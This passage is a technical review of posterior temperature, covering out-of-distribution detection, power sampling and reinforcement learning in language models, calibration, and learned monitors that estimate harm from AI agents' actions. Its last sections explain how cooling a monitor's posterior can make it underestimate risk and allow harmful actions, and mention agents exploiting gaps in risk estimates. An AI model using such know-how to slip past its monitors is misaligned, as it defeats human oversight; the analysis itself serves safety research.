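| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian average was slightly ahead of the ensemble on both datasets, but both specialised methods were far better at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar. Unconstrained weights may explain why HMC performs fairly well here but badly on corrupted images. If an unusual input activates these weights, the sampled networks' predictions differ, which makes the average less accurate and less confident. The lower confidence helps in detecting house numbers, but it is a fault when the input is a noisy image of a familiar object such as a cat.

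Cooling can remove this signal. Suppose network A has posterior probability 0.6 and network B has 0.4. Both give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a familiar photograph of a cat, so their average is 0.9 at every temperature. On a strange image, A gives "cat" 0.95 and B gives it 0.05. At T = 1, the average for the strange image is 0.59, below the familiar photograph's 0.9, so a detector that relies on confidence can pick it out. At T = 0.1, A has 98% of the weight and the average rises to 0.93, so the detector ranks the two images in the wrong order.

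Cooling could also help distinguish familiar images from strange ones. If the posterior at T = 1 is so broad that the networks disagree even about familiar images, sharpening it may raise confidence on those images more than on strange ones. Finding out which effect is larger in a given network requires experiments.

### Few direct tests

Few studies measure how posterior temperature affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fortuin and colleagues found that colder posteriors made detection worse in fully connected and small convolutional networks trained on images of digits or clothing, but better in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Temperatures above 1 generally did not help, so the ordinary posterior, at temperature 1, was about the best choice for the smaller networks.

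Cooling may have helped because the ResNet used data augmentation, which tends to leave a T = 1 posterior too uncertain about familiar images. The ResNet's sampling chains also agreed less with one another than those of most of the smaller networks did, so its result is less reliable. We can't tell whether network size, augmentation or the dataset made the difference without a comparison that turns augmentation off and measures detection again. More recent work hasn't filled this gap, and the comparison of seven methods by Cheng and colleagues did not include detection.

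Some indirect evidence comes from Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. An ordinary deep ensemble has one weight setting per network, as if each network's own part of the posterior had been cooled to T = 0. They added a spread of nearby weight settings around each network and compared the results on image, text and molecular data. They ranked five methods by log-likelihood on familiar data, with 1 as the best rank:

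| Average rank | One network | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No added spread | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Spread from SWAG | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The added spread helped a single network a great deal but hurt a large ensemble, whose members already disagreed a lot. Ensembles with added spread did slightly better on unfamiliar data but often predicted worse on familiar data. This is consistent with Fortuin and colleagues' results on smaller networks, although adding spread is not the same as changing the temperature of one posterior.

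### Why one temperature cannot suit every input

Odgers and colleagues showed that mean-field variational inference with independent Gaussians can be underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones at the same time, although it has a reputation for overconfidence. They proved this for linear regression with the correct prior and noise variance, so a wrong model cannot be the cause.

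An example with two weights shows how this happens. The model predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise, and both weights have a prior variance of 1. In every training example x₁ = x₂, so the data constrain θ₁ + θ₂ but not θ₁ − θ₂. Now consider two test inputs of length 1, one in the same direction as the training inputs (x₁ = x₂) and one at right angles to them (x₁ = −x₂). Suppose the data have reduced the exact posterior variance of the prediction to 0.01 for the first input, while it is still 1 for the second.

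The exact posterior achieves this by making the two weights strongly correlated. The mean-field approximation cannot represent correlation, so it has to settle for one variance d per weight. Odgers and colleagues show that the best choice is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances, here with equal weights:

$$\frac1d=\frac12\cdot\frac1{0.01}+\frac12\cdot\frac11=50.5,\qquad d\approx0.0198$$

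Since the two weights are independent and have the same variance, every input of length 1 now gets a predictive variance of 0.0198. That is about twice the correct value for inputs along the data and about a fiftieth of the correct value for inputs at right angles to the data. Cooling multiplies all these variances by T, so matching the exact posterior requires a different T for each input. The lower half of the table shows the same calculation with 1,024 weights. The training inputs still lie on a single line, and the exact variances are the same.

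| Weights | Test input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.505 |
| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.0198 | 50.5 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.912 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.912 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 weights, the single well-determined direction hardly affects a harmonic mean over all 1,024 directions. The variance therefore stays close to the prior's, and the approximation has learned almost nothing about its training inputs. Familiar inputs then need very strong cooling, and unfamiliar ones need almost no correction.

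The conflict also arises beyond this example. The ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior always average exactly 1, so if the approximation overstates the variance in one direction, it must understate it in another. In the two-weight example, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. Odgers and colleagues also proved that, with equal prior variances, the approximation overstates the variance on average for inputs distributed like the training data. A temperature tuned on such data will therefore tend to be below 1, which will make the understated variances elsewhere even smaller.

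Simulations by Odgers and colleagues followed this pattern. With two weights, the best test NLL came at T below 1 for familiar inputs and above 1 for inputs at right angles to the data. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was far below 1 for familiar inputs and about 1 for those at right angles. On familiar inputs, setting the temperature too low also did much less harm than setting it too high. This may be one reason researchers who test only on familiar data so often end up with very cold posteriors. On real regression datasets, the temperature that brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar test data. It was always higher for unfamiliar data, and often above 1.

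The standard of comparison is the exact posterior at T = 1, which handles both kinds of input correctly in this setting. Two temperatures are needed because the approximation ignores correlations between weights, so a method that keeps those correlations would avoid the need. The evidence for neural networks is still preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain near its training data than the one with 16.

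Changing T in the linear case also doesn't improve detection, because it multiplies every variance by the same number. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC. In the two-weight example, the approximation gives the two test inputs equal variances at any temperature, so their variances can't be used to distinguish them. A classifier's ranking of inputs can change with T, as it did with networks A and B, because its confidence combines the disagreement between networks with the uncertainty of each one.

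### Whether uncertainty is the right signal

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object in principle to using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. That uncertainty is about which of the classifier's labels fits an input, and it can be low even when the input comes from outside the training distribution. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and cats may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats.

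Mistakes of this kind are common. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set the detection threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

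Using only epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs excludes doubt caused by ambiguous images. However, Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To show this, they fitted a three-class Bayesian last layer to features from a trained network. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single weight setting. Cooling affects the likelihood in a similar way to adding data.

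But the argument from unlimited data holds only when the data eventually determine every weight that matters, as they can in a small last layer. Digit images with black borders cannot determine the weights attached to the border pixels, however many images there are, so an exact posterior would remain uncertain about those weights. Young's example of two regions also shows this. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore survive where the training data were uninformative, provided that the prior is broad there and cooling has not removed the uncertainty.

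The rest of the objection is harder to answer. If every plausible network gives the aeroplane the same confident label, the networks do not disagree at T = 1 or any other temperature. Li and colleagues also note that designers build networks to ignore changes such as a shift in position, so a good network's outputs should not reveal such a change. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved detection on most of their benchmarks but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

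The specialised methods also have limits. The Mahalanobis method was nearly perfect on house numbers, but its AUROC was 0.537 when a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to recognise dogs as unfamiliar, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did not reliably put hamsters and mice there.

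## 2022 to 2026: sharpening in language models

Developers routinely sharpen language models, but usually by sharpening the distribution over answers rather than a posterior over weights. A language model normally has one fixed set of weights, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability p(y | x). The algebra of powers is the same as for weight posteriors, but the argument for T = 1 does not carry over, because it concerns a forecast averaged over many networks, and a user normally receives one sampled answer. Also, p(y | x) starts out as a prediction of what text comes next, which need not match the probability that the answer is correct.

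Sharpening can raise accuracy even when a model's probabilities do match its answers' chances of being right. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and each of six others 10%, and these are also their chances of being right. An answer drawn from this distribution is right 22% of the time. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising gives the leading answer 98%, and a drawn answer is then right 39% of the time. But the 98% is badly overconfident, because the leading answer is still right only 40% of the time.

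### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward r(x, y). The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. To keep the model close to its starting point, the base model p, developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from p. The distribution with the highest expected reward after this penalty is

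$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the loss-based update of Bissiri and colleagues, with the base model as the prior and the negative reward as the loss. It has the form of a tempered posterior at T = β, because the power 1/β applies to the reward term e^r but not to the base model.

For example, suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 1 the optimal model solves it 40% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. If the 20% is split between two correct solutions, one with probability 15% and the other 5%, the first remains three times as probable as the second at every β.

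Training on checkable answers often omits the penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) both omit it. As β approaches zero, the distribution given by the formula approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that without a penalty the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response. But their proof also shows that every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective allows this collapse but doesn't require it.

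### Sampling from a power of the base model

Power sampling involves no training and no reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw whole answers from

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

This has the form of a cold posterior at T = 1/α, because the power applies to the entire distribution. With α = 4, the odds between the two correct solutions above would go from 3:1 to 81:1. The two formulas coincide if the reward is the base model's log-probability for the answer, which gives α = 1 + 1/β. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) credits this connection to Tomihari and Sato.

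Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, answers have two tokens, each either A or B. An answer that starts with A always continues with B, while one that starts with B can continue with either token.

| Answer | Base model | Power α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 44% | 55% | 38% |
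| B, A | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| B, B | 28% | 22% | 31% |

Lowering the temperature can make the most probable answer less likely. Suppose the first token is A with probability 44% and B with probability 56%. A leads to a single answer, while B leads to two, each less probable than A's. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, so it favours B at the first token. Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete answers, so it favours A. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where an early choice can look likely and still lead only to improbable continuations.

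Nobody can sum over all possible texts to normalise the power distribution, so Karan and Du use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with a probability that depends on how much more probable it is under p^α, corrected for how likely the sampler was to propose it.
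4. After ten such attempts, add the next block.

With α = 4 and answers of typical length, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Karan and Du compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained the GRPO models on competition mathematics, which MATH500 also tests. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

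| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. However, low temperature alone gave between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement in every row. The comparison on the Phi model is also weak, because GRPO made that model worse at programming than it was before training.

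### When more sharpening helps

Several groups extended the method in 2026. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept the same target distribution but regenerated text from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token had just jumped. These places often mark a decision, such as which proof strategy to use. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 73.1% to 79.0%. It made little difference on the stronger Qwen3-8B-Base (80.2% against 79.5%), where low temperature alone gave 77.3%.

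Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model to produce sharpened answers without running the sampler for every question. The model generates 16 candidate answers, a frozen copy of the original model scores them, and training favours those with more weight under the power distribution. On 250 MATH500 problems, the untrained model scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler, while the trained model scored 78.4% with one answer. They also estimated how much training had sharpened a model by fitting its log-probabilities to the original model's. In a smaller model with a target of α = 4, the fitted exponent was only about 2.

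How far to sharpen depends on the question, as Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved. Let P be the probability of a correct answer at power α, and δ the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta$$

With P = 0.5 and δ = 2, raising α by 0.1 raises accuracy by about five percentage points. With δ = −2, it lowers accuracy by the same amount. Yijie Zhang and colleagues' formula for weight posteriors has a similar structure, in which cooling helps if the networks that fit the training data best also predict new data best. In both cases, sharpening moves probability towards what is already probable, which helps only if that is also right. On 20 mathematics problems, Xiao and colleagues found that using α = 4 for every problem gave an accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using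 the best power for each problem would have.

Karan and Du, Zhou and colleagues, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not measure calibration in their main experiments. Karan and Du plot what they call confidence, which measures how concentrated the next-token distributions are, not how often the answers are right. Someone who needs a probability as well as an answer could draw the answer from the sharpened distribution and take its probability from the original one. In the example with seven answers, they would report 40% instead of 98%.

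### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Concern about how reinforcement learning affects calibration began with training on human preferences. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model trained this way was overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 corrected much of this overconfidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before this kind of training and clearly less so afterwards. Temperature scaling can exactly undo sharpening that raises all the probabilities to the same power, but it generally can't undo the effect of a reward that changes which answers the model considers more likely.

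Confidence is harder to measure in models that write out their reasoning. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the answer's tokens is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Researchers therefore use the token probabilities of the whole response, or ask the model to state its confidence.

Ma and colleagues began with reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence bin by bin, for several existing models on competition mathematics. Every model had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition problems:

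| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, but their figures only partly support this. ECE fell on both measures, and overconfidence rose only when they measured it by token probabilities. They define overconfidence as the part of the ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It therefore cannot be larger than the ECE, but it is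 in two of the four rows, so the overconfidence figures are hard to interpret. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern in stated confidence after training Qwen2.5-7B on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. The last column shows results when training also included a reward for calibration.

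| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Reward for correctness | Calibration reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

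With a reward for correctness alone, ECE fell on the kind of task the model had trained on and rose on the others. Accuracy and ECE add up to roughly 100% in every row of that column, as expected if the model always states about 100% confidence. The ECE on familiar tasks apparently fell because accuracy moved closer to that constant confidence, not because the model had learned to state lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same split with Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, where ECE fell from 34.4% to 31.5% on mathematics and rose from 46.9% to 51.5% on general reasoning.

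Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. If correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, favouring correct answers also raises average confidence. But in the proof they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating how the calibration error changes. In their set-up, a small training step raises accuracy in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the current accuracy. It raises average confidence by the increase in accuracy multiplied by the difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers. That difference is at most 1, so confidence can't rise faster than accuracy and the gap between them does not widen. This is consistent with the falling ECE in their results. The set-up holds each response's confidence constant, however, so it leaves out one source of overconfidence, the rise in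 token probabilities during real training.

### Overconfidence from one line of an algorithm

In some settings, the cause of overconfidence is much more specific. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of random events and rewarded each prediction with the log-probability it gave to the actual outcome. This is a strictly proper score, so honest probabilities should earn the most. GRPO nevertheless produced extreme predictions. For each of the predictions sampled for one prompt, it computes an advantage, which determines how strongly to reinforce that prediction:

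$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model samples two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.69 if it doesn't. On average it is worse by 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.04, so training should favor the 80% prediction. But with only two predictions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1 however much their scores differ, so the large penalty for a confident mistake shrinks to the size of the small reward for a confident success. The 90% prediction then gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, and training reinforces it.

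Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with a version that skips the division and with PPO and RLOO, which never use it. They used artificial data and a laboratory dataset in which Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

| ECE | Artificial data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
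| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at about 75% on the artificial data and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. The result applies to models rewarded for their probabilities, and it does not show that the same division causes overconfidence in mathematics, where the usual reward does not depend on stated confidence.

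### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R=\mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\}-\big(q-\mathbb{1}\{\text{correct}\}\big)^2$$

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average, while stating 70% earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, stating the true probability p earns p² on average, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Log-loss would not guarantee this, because its penalties are too large. Stating an honest 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

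The calibration reward cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks the ECE roughly halved but was still above 0.2. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to judge the first model's answers, matched the calibration reward's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it requires a second large model and was less calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

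Studies disagree about whether rewarding calibration lowers accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Damani and colleagues' reward reduced average accuracy on mathematics to 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues avoided this loss by applying the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the tokens of the stated confidence, which gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with the same base model, Qwen3-8B, and found no such loss. Accuracy on mathematics was 65.3% with Damani and colleagues' reward, 64.7% with the separated rewards and 64.2% with no calibration reward. The loss therefore probably depends on details of the training run.

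Wang and colleagues identified a different obstacle in the models they examined, which stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model samples, so it can rarely reinforce low confidence values. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

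Their remedy is a round of supervised training beforehand. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers: the model's success rate on that question, and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, correct answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The training uses equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model learns to use the whole scale. This training, followed by Damani and colleagues' method, reduced the ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general reasoning, with slightly higher accuracy on both.

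A model can also list several answers with a confidence for each, which preserves alternatives that sharpening would suppress. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that counted the correct answers in such a list and subtracted the average Brier score of the confidences. On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

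### A posterior over a small part of the weights

Fine-tuning can make a posterior over weights practical again. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, this leaves 65,536 weights to learn instead of 16.8 million, few enough for an approximate posterior. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) used the Laplace approximation to place a Gaussian around the fine-tuned LoRA weights, then averaged the predictions over it. This made their fine-tuned Llama models much better calibrated, with little change in accuracy.

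Temperature has its original meaning here. As in Pitas and Arbel's experiments, cooling shrinks the Gaussian towards the trained model. That model is often overconfident after fine-tuning on a small dataset, so good calibration may require less cooling than it did for the image classifiers that were underconfident at T = 1.

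## 2024 to 2026: temperature in learned monitors that estimate risk

Sharpening can make a monitor unsafe without changing its accuracy. Harm is rare, so a monitor that never predicts it is nearly always right. Operators compare the probability of harm with a threshold, usually far below 50%, to decide whether to block an action. If missing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking minimizes expected loss whenever that probability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Sharpening that lowers an estimate from 5% to 1% then lets the action through, but accuracy stays the same because both estimates count as predictions of "harmless".

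### Two estimates that cooling lowers

Suppose an AI agent has taken one kind of action 20 times without causing harm, and the monitor starts with a uniform prior on the rate of harm θ. The likelihood is (1−θ)²⁰, and the estimated probability that the next action causes harm is 1/22, or 4.5%. With a 2% threshold, the monitor blocks the action. At T = 0.1 the likelihood becomes (1−θ)²⁰⁰, the estimate falls to 1/202, or 0.5%, and the monitor allows the action. Cooling has the same effect here as adding 180 harmless cases that never happened. Even if the true rate is 3%, 20 actions in a row will cause no harm 54% of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence that the rate is below the threshold. A developer with good reason to think that harm is rarer can express this in the prior instead.

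Cooling can also remove the influence of theories with little posterior weight. For example, if one theory has 90% of the posterior and assigns harm a probability of 1%, cooling can suppress another theory that has 10% of the posterior and assigns harm a probability of 50%.

| Temperature | Weight of the first theory | Weight of the second | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 5.9% |
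| 1/2 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 1.0% |

At T = 0.1, the monitor's risk estimate for this action is almost exactly the same 1.0% as for one that is 99% safe under both theories, so rescaling the output afterwards can't separate the two.

The direction of the change depends on how the posterior is divided among theories. Cooling favours the theories that are individually most probable, even when a much larger group of theories gives a different estimate. If nine theories with 10% posterior probability each put the risk at 1%, all ten theories have equal weight and cooling changes nothing. If that 90% is instead spread over ninety theories with 1% posterior probability each, the alarming theory is the most probable one, and cooling to T = 1/2 raises the risk estimate from 5.9% to 27%.

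Mean-field approximations and data augmentation often make a posterior too broad, and then cooling can help. Suppose exact computation would give the two theories weights of 99% and 1%, but a crude approximation gives them 90% and 10%. The correct estimate is 1.5%, below the threshold, but the monitor reports 5.9% and raises a false alarm. Cooling to T = 1/2 lowers the estimate to 1.6% and removes the false alarm. The developer sees the same 90% and 10% whether those weights are correct or too broad, so they need data on actual outcomes to know whether cooling is a correction or a mistake.

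### A bound that relies on the minority

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the highest probability of harm that any theory gives, rather than an average over theories. They assume that one of the theories is correct, without knowing which. An average can be lower than the correct theory's probability of harm, but the maximum can't. Since a single absurd theory could then block every action, they consider only theories that the data D leave plausible.

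Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a proposed action x, the monitor picks the theory τ that maximises

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm. After enough observations, this is never below the true probability. The theorem does not say how many are enough. In the example above, the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the monitor picks the second theory and reports 50%.

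A second result drops the assumption of independent observations, because an agent that learns as it acts does not produce them. It uses a set of theories ranked by posterior weight. A theory is in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability. With two theories that were equally probable at the start, α = 0.04 is small enough for δ = 10%. The second theory's posterior weight of 10% is above the 4% threshold, so it stays in the set and the bound is 50%.

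Both results require that the candidate theories are countable, that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero, and that the posterior can be computed exactly. They also assume a data source informative about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that an agent learns to exploit gaps in the risk estimate.

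They tested the guardrails on a small gambling problem. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each described by ten binary features. A hidden vector of ten binary values determines each machine's average reward, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over all 1,024 possible vectors. Any reward above a set limit makes the machine explode and ends the episode, so pursuing high rewards risks an explosion. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps. A guardrail forbids any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold.

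Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The bound has a guarantee that the average lacks, but it gave no clear practical advantage in this test.

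The experiment did not vary the temperature of the posterior, but its results suggest what cooling might do. At α = 1 the set contains only the most probable theory, which is also the only theory with any weight in a posterior at T = 0, unless there are ties. Guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the probability of harm for actions where it was truly 50%. Across all actions they still overestimated harm more often than not, because most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions. A monitor can therefore look cautious on average and still underestimate the most serious risks.

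### What cooling does to the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues state their bounds for the ordinary posterior. They suggest low temperatures only as a way to find the cautious theory, by sampling theories at a low or gradually falling temperature. This search is safe if it sharpens the whole product of plausibility and harm, because raising a product to a power does not change which theory maximises it. Cooling the posterior alone can change which theory that is. In the example at T = 1/2, the products become 0.0099 and 0.0061, so the first rule switches to the first theory and its estimate falls from 50% to 1%. The second rule's estimate also falls to 1%, because the second theory's weight of 1.2% is now below α.

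The guarantee for dependent observations rests on a lemma about the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. The lemma says that this inverse is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value. A short calculation shows what happens to the lemma under tempering. Write π for prior probabilities, L for likelihoods, an asterisk for the true theory and η = 1/T for the power. Then

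$$\frac{1}{p_T(\tau_*\mid D)}=1+\sum_{j\ne *}\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_*}\left(\frac{L_j}{L_*}\right)^{\eta}$$

A new observation z multiplies the term for rival j by (p_j(z)/p_*(z))^η. Since the true theory generates z, the expected value of this factor is

$$\sum_z p_*(z)\left(\frac{p_j(z)}{p_*(z)}\right)^{\eta}=\sum_z p_j(z)^{\eta}\,p_*(z)^{1-\eta}$$

At η = 1, the right-hand side is a sum of the rival's probabilities, which is at most 1. For η between 0 and 1, it is at most (Σp_j)^η(Σp_*)^(1−η) by Hölder's inequality, which is also 1. So the lemma holds at T = 1 and for every warmer posterior. For η above 1, the expected factor can exceed 1, and the lemma fails. Grünwald and van Ommen used the same kind of sum to find how much warming a wrong model needs. Here the model contains the truth, so it needs no warming, but cooling is still unsafe.

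Suppose a coin is fair, but a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9. Each head multiplies the rival theory's ordinary odds by 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2.

| Temperature | Average factor per toss | Typical factor per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 1.64 | 0.36 |

The typical factor is the geometric mean, which determines what happens in a long run. By this measure cooling looks attractive, because the posterior usually concentrates on the true hypothesis sooner. The average factor is higher because in unusual runs the early data happen to favour the rival hypothesis, and cooling squares the rival's lead.

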